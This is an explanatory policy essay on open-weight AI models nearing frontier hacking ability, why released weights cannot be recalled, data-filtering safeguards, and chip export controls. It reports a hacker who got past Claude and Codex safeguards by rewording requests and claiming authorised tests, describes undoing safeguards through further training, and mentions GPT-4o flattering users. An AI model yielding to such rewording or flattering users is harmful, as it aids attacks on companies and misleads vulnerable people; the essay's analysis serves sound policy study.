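One part of the study used 70 short tasks, including finding flaws in programs, attacking websites and breaking encryption. A technically educated novice could usually solve the easiest 18, while the hardest 8 required more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

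The other part simulated a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished level with Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for hacking. V4-Pro was therefore more than seven months behind the frontier on this test, outside the range in AISI's headline.

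That headline lag is 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months in AISI's internal tests of models released between January and September 2025. The researchers trust the network results less because they had few simulated networks. They also could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it lost track of a long plan. They made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

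The open models were also cheaper. A full-length attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. On the short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro $0.28.

AISI warned against projecting the result forward. GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro matched hosted models from February 2026 or earlier. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. The study does not predict when open models will make similar jumps.

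Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the previous trend on an index of about fifteen hacking benchmarks, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. The jump was mainly in exploit development, or turning a known flaw into a working attack. Earlier models were already good at finding flaws, so the Aisle result that Schneier relies on concerns the part of hacking capability that had already spread.

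If the old trend had continued, hosted models would have reached Mythos Preview's level around November 2026, and open models 4 to 7 months later, between March and June 2027. This forecast assumes that open models follow the trend and cannot make jumps of their own. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (July 2026) said the break in the trend made the catch-up time hard to predict.

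### Have open models reached Mythos Preview's level?

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 in July, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it better than GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading models. In the network attack, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable hosted models completed it in six and seven.

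The gap was wider in exploit development. The institutes used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Models earn credit for each stage of an attack, up to running arbitrary code on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, which the strongest models reached on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, a separate test by the security company Irregular, similarly found that the model could sustain long attacks but solved nothing in the company's hardest set.

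In mid-August, about four months after Mythos Preview appeared, Z.ai launched GLM-5.3. It said the model had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects and beaten leading American models on a benchmark called CyberGym, though not on several others, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). The CyberGym result means little, because Epoch AI had already judged that the best models were about as good as that test could measure. On ExploitBench, a more informative test, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent, more than twice its predecessor's score, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026). 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026) reported that Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that the model's ability to develop exploits had more than doubled.

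Anthropic researchers concluded in September that models with abilities like Mythos Preview's "have now arrived", because Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, since it competes with Z.ai and had justified restricting the release of Mythos Preview by predicting that such models would arrive. Irregular was more reserved in its assessment. It found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 complex attacks at least once, the best result it had recorded for an open model, but still trailed the leaders (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026).

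The best direct comparison is Epoch's hacking index. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160, GPT-5.5 scored 162 and Mythos Preview scored 165. They caution that some scores rest on only a few tests. On this evidence, GLM-5.3, an open model, came close to matching Mythos Preview much sooner than the old trend implied.

Mantell and Stewart put the lag in hacking at six to seven months, longer than AISI's lower figure. They counted back from October, while AISI counted from each model's release. Counted from GLM-5.3's launch in August, the lag on the same scores is roughly four to five months, so the two estimates are not evidence that the gap widened over the summer.

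Hosted models have since improved, and the best scored 171 on Epoch's index in October. On 1 December AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that these two OpenAI models had broken into a better-defended simulated network in every completed attempt. Nobody had deliberately planted a way into the network, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had never broken into it. So although the capability that caused alarm last spring is nearly public, it may be some time before this winter's is.

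A developer can also deliberately limit what its model can do. Moonshot reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's offensive hacking ability before releasing it, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). The model led all open-weight models in general ability. Its hacking results may therefore understate what Moonshot could have released, though the reduction may not last if outsiders can train the ability back in.

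### The dispute over distillation

On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

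Distillation is not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' outputs to build competitors. Chinese officials have reportedly defended it as a standard technique. An unnamed American official said in Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

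If followers depend on distillation, American companies could lengthen the lag by catching fraudulent accounts, hiding their models' reasoning and checking who their customers are. If followers would do nearly as well without distillation, these measures would inconvenience honest customers and gain little time.

Kimi K3 was only about three months behind frontier US models in general ability but could not finish a single exploit on ExploitBench. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the difference. This could be because the American companies' public models refuse or block most requests for exploits, so a model trained on their answers would see few examples. But Moonshot may instead have put little effort into K3's hacking ability.

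GLM-5.3 is harder to explain by distillation alone. It came close to Mythos Preview in exploit development, even though Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. Z.ai could have learned from another strong model or got around the access restrictions. It could also have developed the skill through its own training, since a computer can check whether an exploit works and DeepSeek had published a method for training on checkable problems. It is not clear from the public evidence which of these happened.

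It is also unclear how much catch-up there is to explain, since the gap narrowed in AISI's hacking tests, grew slightly on Epoch's general index and stayed flat in Dborin's average. Even if distillation were the largest single cause of the catch-up, a government could not infer from that how many months it would gain by stopping it. A company that copies answers still needs chips and engineers to build a large model that can learn from them.

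### From having a model to using it

Publishing a model's weights doesn't mean everyone can run it. At half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3 needs the combined memory of 44 of the most expensive gaming graphics cards. People can run smaller models at home, but these are less capable. In Epoch AI's *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year*, Somala and Emberson (2025) found that a single gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best from 6 to 12 months earlier. They noted that the real delay may be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks.

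People without the hardware can rent it cheaply, as AISI's prices show. But the rental company knows who pays and can end the service, so a criminal who needs secrecy has to buy the equipment, use stolen accounts or settle for a weaker model.

Skill also limits use, because a user who cannot tell a real flaw from a plausible mistake gets much less from the same model than an expert does. In May 2026, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* reported that when the strongest models searched the products of Palo Alto Networks, a security company, about 30 percent of the flaws they flagged were false alarms. The rate fell once the company had trained the model on the software it was searching. When the developers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised several false alarms.

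A good benchmark score may also not carry over to ordinary work. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, the open-weight models struggled even when the instructions were clear. Cloutier and colleagues are more positive, and consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic a lot of money.

In biology, an answer is even harder to put to use. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the safety organisation SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading hosted models on both biological and hacking tasks. But a person who wants to make a pathogen also needs materials, equipment and laboratory practice, which the model's weights don't provide.

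Software attacks have fewer such obstacles, and those obstacles shrink as models become able to work without human help. In one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step takeover of a network on its own. The network had no active defenders, and the model started with access to it, which a real attacker would first have to obtain. An attacker who gained access to a similarly weak network and could pay for ten attempts would not need to know how any of the steps worked.

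## What happens when someone tries to withdraw a released model

If criminals began to use Kimi K3 in this way, Moonshot could not withdraw it, whereas the developer of a hosted model could. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that OpenAI could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. A government can also restrict a hosted model and later reverse the decision, as the United States did in June 2026.

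Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can make more at almost no cost, and each copy works as well as the original. A developer who deletes the original therefore removes only one of an unknown number of copies. People who run the model on their own machines send nothing to the developer, so the developer sees no sign of misuse and has no account to ban. The developer can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it. AISI calls the resulting risk persistent and irreversible where a model has dangerous capabilities. It also counts this permanence as a benefit, because a company that builds on an open-weight model knows that the developer cannot change or retire it.

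### Uren's argument

Some sceptics conclude that restricting the best hosted models is pointless too. Tom Uren, who writes a newsletter on cybersecurity policy, argued this in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026). The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had just warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. Uren wrote that open-weight models were already very useful for hacking and improving quickly, and that users could easily remove their safeguards. He called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He wanted governments to spend less effort on export bans and compulsory guardrails and more on securing computer systems, because everyone would eventually have a model as good as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on their desk.

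His main example is a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies. The hacker worked from a server he had also broken into, and its owner passed the hacker's files to security researchers at OALABS. They recovered more than 1,000 sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two agents that rely on hosted models. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), he often gave instructions as vague as "recon this" and left Claude to find a way in, write the attack code and collect the data. He also asked Claude to edit a CV with his full name on it. He told the agents that his attacks were authorised security tests. Claude flagged nine violations of its usage policy and Codex flagged one, but he usually got past them by rewording his request. The logs do not show whether he made money from the stolen data.

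The hacker used hosted models, so the case is direct evidence only about those. Their safeguards did little to stop a persistent novice, which seriously weakens the claim that keeping a model on a server keeps it from criminals. Identity checks might not have helped either. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* reports that he had copied a software developer's entire Claude installation, so he would have passed as a legitimate customer.

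Uren extends this case to open-weight models by saying that the hacker could "easily" have achieved the same with Qwen 3.6, which runs on a user's own machine, but he cites no test of this. OALABS said only that less restrictive models such as Kimi could likely replicate the attacks. AISI's network test makes that plausible for GLM-5.2, which matched the Claude model that the hacker used, but not for DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The test also left out the step of gaining access, which the hacker had to do himself. Uren also wrote that open-weight models were speeding up the work of expert users, but the hacker was not an expert.

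Hosting a model still gives its developer a chance to notice misuse. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that used Claude Code. It concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had targeted about thirty organisations and had already broken into a few of them. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, the model's developer could not have seen how it was being used.

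The models criminals choose are some evidence of how good the alternatives are. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reported that hackers of all skill levels were using mostly closed models. If open-weight models were just as good and unmonitored, more hackers should have switched to them. But the finding comes from Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, which relied on logs left by tools such as Claude Code and Codex, so hackers who ran their own models were less likely to appear in the sample. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) found users of criminal forums recommending self-hosted open-weight models to avoid monitoring.

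Even if Uren is right about Qwen, his example involves hacking that hosted models could already do in late 2025. The debate he called moot was about Mythos, which could do much more, and no open-weight model matched even the preview version when he wrote. GLM-5.3 came close two months later, so he was right that the advantage would be short. Ordinary hacking no longer requires a frontier model, but that does not settle what to do about abilities only frontier models have.

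### Takedowns in practice

In August 2024 the company Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image model, from its page on Hugging Face. Users uploaded an identical copy, and programs that had fetched the model from the old address only had to be updated with the new address.

Civitai, a site for sharing image models, attempted a much larger removal in May 2025, when it banned models that imitate real people. It cited pressure from payment processors and new laws, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Most of these models were adapters, small files that adjust a general image model to draw a particular person, and many users made sexual images with them without that person's consent. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) had counted over 34,000 such models with almost 15 million downloads. *Perpetuating Misogyny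 with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) found a similar number, about 15 percent of the 221,304 files it surveyed on Civitai.

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models under the new policy, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Its users had started saving copies before the ban took effect. 404 Media found more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face, about a tenth of the total. Other copies certainly remained on people's own computers, and some may have been on other sites. The uploaders gave the Hugging Face copies names such as "Test model", so searching the site for a celebrity did not find them. Visitors had to know about a separate website that matched the old Civitai listings to the new copies.

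*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) examined a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where people ask others to make sexual images of real people. Over 41 days in early 2026, the researchers collected working links to 1,451 models that their publishers described as sexual. Nearly all the links led to one archive of models that other sites had removed, and the original sites had deleted 63 percent of the models in that archive at least once. Many deleted models therefore remain available, but the study can't show what share, because it counted only working links.

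None of these studies measured whether people made fewer images after the ban. Removal made the models harder to find, but its effect on the number of images depends on who makes them. People making requests on the 4chan board generally lacked the skills to make images themselves, and relied on a small group of producers, the most active of whom posted 780 items. A takedown could therefore stop nearly every casual user and still hardly reduce the output, as long as these producers kept their copies. Producers also had newer tools that can work from a single photograph, without an adapter for the person in it, and 56 percent of the images and videos that Cui and colleagues identified were of people who were not celebrities. In July 2026 the non-profit AI Forensics found that Hugging Face was still hosting tools that make sexual deepfakes, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued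 with AI models generating adult deepfakes*.

Elsewhere in the same newsletter, Uren defends incomplete enforcement in discussing Operation Endgame, an international police campaign against networks that spread malicious software. Several of the networks returned within about six months, but he considers the raids worthwhile because criminals had to spend time and effort rebuilding and grew more suspicious of one another. He compares the work to mowing a lawn. Taking down a model achieves less, because someone who restores a deleted file has nothing to rebuild. Still, if repeated disruption is worth the effort against criminal networks, the return of some deleted models does not by itself show that removing them was useless.

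### Safeguards that survive modification

Since nobody can recall the copies, a developer might try to publish a model that stays safe no matter who uses it. Training it to refuse dangerous requests does not achieve this, because an attacker can remove the refusals and the dangerous knowledge will still be in the model.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning dangerous material at all. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. A program searched every document for terms associated with biological threats. The strictest version discarded all documents with two or more such terms, 8 or 9 percent of the total. In a milder version, a small AI model reviewed the flagged documents from the last phase of training and kept the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1 percent as much compute as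 training.

The researchers tested the models on relatively harmless biology questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on these questions, and about as well on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to undo the protection by training the models further on the missing subject, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtering withstood more than ten times as much of this further training as safeguards added after the original training did.

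O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information included in a request, and that none of their defences withstood further training combined with such information. They admit that 300 million tokens is not much, because anyone who can manage 100 steps of training can manage thousands more at little extra cost. They expected suitable training text to be harder to obtain. The collection they used, with its related datasets and tests, had cost over $200,000 to make.

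*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that someone who already had the text could reverse the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard with less than $100 of computing. Its own experiments used models that learn patterns in protein sequences. Developers usually publish the weights of such models, and Evo 2 and ESM3-open were trained without data on certain viruses or viral proteins as a precaution. Maiwald and colleagues did the same with models of up to 3 billion parameters. The models became worse at predicting viral proteins, but further training on the missing sequences, which are in public databases, restored their performance at a cost of about $80 for the largest. Filtering gives more protection when the missing material is hard to find, though an attacker who has found it may need the model less.

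Newer methods make the missing knowledge harder to restore, at least in relative terms. Rathi and Radford (*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, 2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30. Both effects grew with model size.

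Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and regularly interrupted training with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. At about 1 billion parameters, an attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens of further training to bring the model up to the unfiltered one's level, about 20 times the 0.1 million needed after filtering alone. But the absolute amount is what matters to an attacker, and it was still tiny, at about 0.01 percent of the tokens used in the model's original training. The amount rose with the size of the model, so it might become a serious obstacle for very large ones, but nobody in these studies tested that. Kimi K3 is about 400 times as large as the models in *Deep Ignorance*.

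Hacking may be harder to filter out of training data than biology. Casper and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering can limit harmful abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, such as attack and defence in cybersecurity. A model that had never read about software flaws would be bad at finding and fixing them. They also say that enough further training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make this difficult enough.

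### Each new model is a new decision

Supporters of restriction can accept all this and still reply that a released model makes only its own level of capability public. Z.ai cannot withdraw GLM-5.3, so restricting a hosted model that is no better at hacking would do little to stop anyone able to run GLM-5.3. But its release did not give anyone the abilities of the stronger hosted models. For that, somebody has to train an open-weight model that matches them and decide to publish it, and they can test it, weaken it or give it to defenders first. Moonshot weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro even though it had already published Kimi K3.

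The strong reading of "the genie is out of the bottle" fails because being unable to recall a published model doesn't mean being unable to slow the spread of the next one. A model becomes impossible to recall only once its weights leave the developer's control. The takedowns at Civitai and Hugging Face all came after that point, so they are poor evidence about a rule that applies before it.

The weaker versions of the claim still hold. Some capabilities are already public, and the next may follow within months, because one developer can keep a capability from the public only until another publishes an equivalent. According to Aspen Digital, six of the seven best open-weight models in early July 2026 were Chinese, so an American rule about releasing weights would not have bound most of the leading developers.

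Better harnesses and further training can also raise a model's capability long after its release, so that capability is less fixed than the defenders assume in their reply. The six smaller models that DeepSeek improved with R1's answers were versions of Llama and Qwen that Meta and Alibaba had already published. Tests before release measure what people can do with a model at that time, so a developer would need to leave a margin for what people will learn to do with it later.

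Developers cannot undo the release of a model, but they can still release it after waiting, so they have good reason to wait when tests point to a serious danger. Irreversibility does not justify holding back every model, because releasing a harmless one is just as irreversible.

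## Controlling chips and data centres

Advocates of control often see hardware as the best place to act because American law can make training chips harder for a developer in Beijing to get, even though it cannot make that developer wait before publishing a model's weights. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms because governments can detect, count and withhold it, and only a few companies supply it.

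Unlike a model's weights, which anyone can copy, every additional chip has to be manufactured. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. Three companies supply nearly all the fast memory these chips need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

Large training runs are also hard to hide. The biggest AI supercomputers contain more than 100,000 chips and use as much power as a medium-sized city, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Even a run of 10^26 operations, a common legal threshold, needs a big site. An H100, Nvidia's standard AI chip of 2023, can do about 10^15 operations a second, and training typically achieves around 40 percent of that. The run would need 29,000 H100s for 100 days and cost about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour.

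### Four instruments

Since October 2022 the United States has required an export licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. The Commerce Department can refuse a licence or attach conditions to it. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, a chip one generation behind its best, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent of the revenue. Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s under these licences, as Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

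Export licences do little to stop a Chinese company from renting chips in another country, so some advocates also want cloud companies to check their customers' identities. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the names, addresses and payment details of foreign customers, and report any who trained a large model that could help with hacking. It had not completed the rule when the Biden administration ended a year later.

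A reporting rule requires developers to tell the government about training runs above a certain size, but not to ask permission. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the threshold at 10^26 operations, more than any publicly known model had used at the time. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and requires the developer to notify the European Commission. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, uses a threshold of 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning toward it.

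Location checks are meant to reveal whether an exported chip has left the country it went to. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a random number and times how long the chip takes to sign it with a secret key and send it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. A delay can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. As long as nobody has extracted the key, the check can show that a chip sold to Singapore has not gone to China, but not which building it is in or who is using it.

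### Why a fixed threshold stops working

Suppose that a law covers every training run above 10^26 operations, and that a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 8 × 10^26. Ho and colleagues estimated that, for language models, better algorithms halve the compute needed every eight months. At that rate, the compute needed for the capability would fall to the law's threshold in two years. The costs below start from the same $2 per chip-hour and assume that chips' performance per dollar doubles every two years.

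| Years after the capability appears | Operations needed | Cost of compute | Does the law cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 × 10^26 | $1.1 billion | Yes |
| 1 | 2.8 × 10^26 | $280 million | Yes |
| 2 | 1 × 10^26 | $70 million | Borderline |
| 3 | 3.5 × 10^25 | $17 million | No |
| 4 | 1.3 × 10^25 | $4 million | No |

If algorithmic progress halves the compute needed for the capability every 5 to 14 months, which is the plausible range, the law would stop covering the capability after 15 to 42 months. The government could lower the threshold to 10^25 to cover it in the fourth year, but by then thousands of organisations might be able to afford the training run. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* identified this problem in 2023.

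A fixed threshold also becomes too broad. The compute used for the most notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. If this continued for four years, the largest runs would be about 280 times as big, and a threshold of 10^26 would cover many models far from the frontier. A threshold has to rise to keep singling out the frontier but fall to keep catching a particular danger, so a law with a single number can't do both for long. Such a law is best used to identify new models that deserve testing, which gives officials a year or two to find out what a capability can do before small developers can afford it.

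### The AI Diffusion Rule

The most ambitious attempt to control compute worldwide never took effect. The Biden administration published its AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, a week before leaving office. It would have let 18 allies buy advanced chips almost freely and kept the near-total ban on sales to China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes. Most other countries would have faced a national limit equivalent to about 50,000 H100s through 2027, with exemptions for small orders and for companies that met security standards.

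The rule also required licences to export the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted all published weights, as well as those of any unpublished model less capable than the best open-weight one, since a hostile government would have little reason to steal such a model. As open models improved, more unpublished models would have automatically become exempt, so the government would not have had to keep guarding capabilities that were already public.

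Nvidia and others objected that buyers who could not get enough American chips would turn to Chinese ones. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, calling it burdensome and bad for relations with other countries. The attempt supports part of the sceptics' case, because the United States had planned to ration chips to most of the world to keep them from reaching one country through others. It does not show whether the limits would have worked.

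### Running models and splitting up training

A training threshold also misses any ability a model gains after training. Reasoning models do better when they work on a problem for longer, and any model does better with more attempts. Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated network attack in one of ten tries. If its true success rate is one in ten and the attempts are independent, 22 attempts would give a 90 percent chance of at least one success. A developer can also use distillation to put some of a large model's ability into a smaller one that falls below the threshold.

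This objection applies less to chip controls, because running a model also takes chips. The controls matter most for large-scale uses. A criminal can rent enough hardware for a few dozen attempts, but a government that wants to run a million agents, or a company with a hundred million customers, needs whole data centres. Limiting chip exports could therefore considerably restrict a state's use of AI while hardly affecting a small gang.

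Developers might also avoid a rule about large sites by spreading a training run over many small ones. Normally the chips exchange results after every training step, which requires very fast connections. In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers described a method, DiLoCo, in which each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes. Prime Intellect used a version of it in 2024 to train a 10-billion-parameter model on three continents, though the run used less than a thousandth of 10^26 operations.

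China has built a network that could help developers split a training run across data centres. It connects 40 cities, and its operators claim it achieves 98 percent of the efficiency of a single data centre, according to *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a blog post by the data-centre contractor Introl. Nobody has shown that a frontier model can be trained that way. Ten sites with 2,900 H100s each are much easier to overlook than one with 29,000, but the run needs just as many chips, and somebody still has to buy them. Dispersal is therefore a bigger problem for rules about data centres than for export controls.

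### Diverted chips and the bills to track them

Some buyers evade the export rules on chips. Until American prosecutors brought indictments in 2025, Nvidia argued that its chips were not being smuggled into China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026). On 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded to a Senate committee that computers containing Nvidia chips had reached China illegally, as The Korea Times reported in *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted any chips, and said the company had no proof against Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer that the Justice Department is investigating.

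The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That would be enough for several large training runs. But smugglers and their customers take legal risks and pay extra because they cannot order the chips openly, so smuggling is also evidence that the controls restrict supply.

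Congress is close to requiring checks on exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, Bloomberg Government reported in *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill along with two others. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act would restrict Chinese purchases of chipmaking equipment and give allies 150 days to adopt similar rules. Faisal points out that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but as of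 5 December none of the three measures was law.

The tracking requirement has become more flexible since 2025. The text that the House Rules Committee (2025) received that August required each chip to have, before export, a mechanism for verifying its location. The March 2026 version would also accept "periodic on-site audits or inventories" and let the Commerce Department choose among the methods. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that a data centre owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips beforehand, and that the department would have up to a year to impose the requirement.

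The chip industry's trade association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this, but it announced on 30 November that specialised cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its software for tracking processors, which suggests that tracking is feasible.

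Even perfect tracking would not stop Chinese companies from renting chips that stay abroad. In November they were trying to rent more because they feared new restrictions, according to a Reuters report in The Korea Times, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). A fourth bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the Commerce Department stop such rentals, and the AI Overwatch Act now contains similar language. Enforcing either bill would require cloud companies to know who their customers really are.

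### Checks on ordinary customers

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government needs identity checks of this kind even to enforce its existing policies. The effect of these checks on ordinary customers depends on how much computing a customer can rent before a check is required. A customer who rents $140 million of computing for one training run has surely signed a contract and spoken to a salesperson, so an identity check would add little. If the threshold were 10^24 operations, a run costing $1.4 million would require a check, and the rule would cover many start-ups and university laboratories. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal applied to foreign customers of any size, so a cloud company would have had to ask every customer for information to find out who was foreign.

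Billing records show how many chips a customer used and for how long, but not what for. Training a model, serving one to the public and simulating a new drug can all produce similar bills. To tell them apart, a government would need technical data about each customer's work, which may be confidential. The sceptics' warning about surveillance is therefore weak if the threshold is high enough to cover only a few dozen companies, but strong if the threshold keeps falling as the same capability takes less computing power to reach.

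Location checks can reveal less about customers, because the chip only has to return a signed number. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies for the bill, adds that the checks would let officials approve more exports, since the alternative is to restrict whole regions where chips might be diverted. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects that any such feature gives attackers something new to exploit. The risk is greater if the feature can also disable the chip. Foreign buyers may distrust even a harmless version. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chip, and the company denied installing any.

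### China's own chips

Export controls would accomplish little if China could make enough chips itself. Huawei, its leading designer of AI chips, runs one of the country's largest data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses evidence including satellite images and company disclosures to estimate that the site has the computing power of 81,000 H100s and cost $6.4 billion. In November 2026 Epoch put the site's capacity at about 7 percent of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee.

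Epoch AI expects Horinger to grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. But the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch's count. If the forecast held and the trend continued, Horinger would have less than 3 percent of the largest site's capacity in early 2028.

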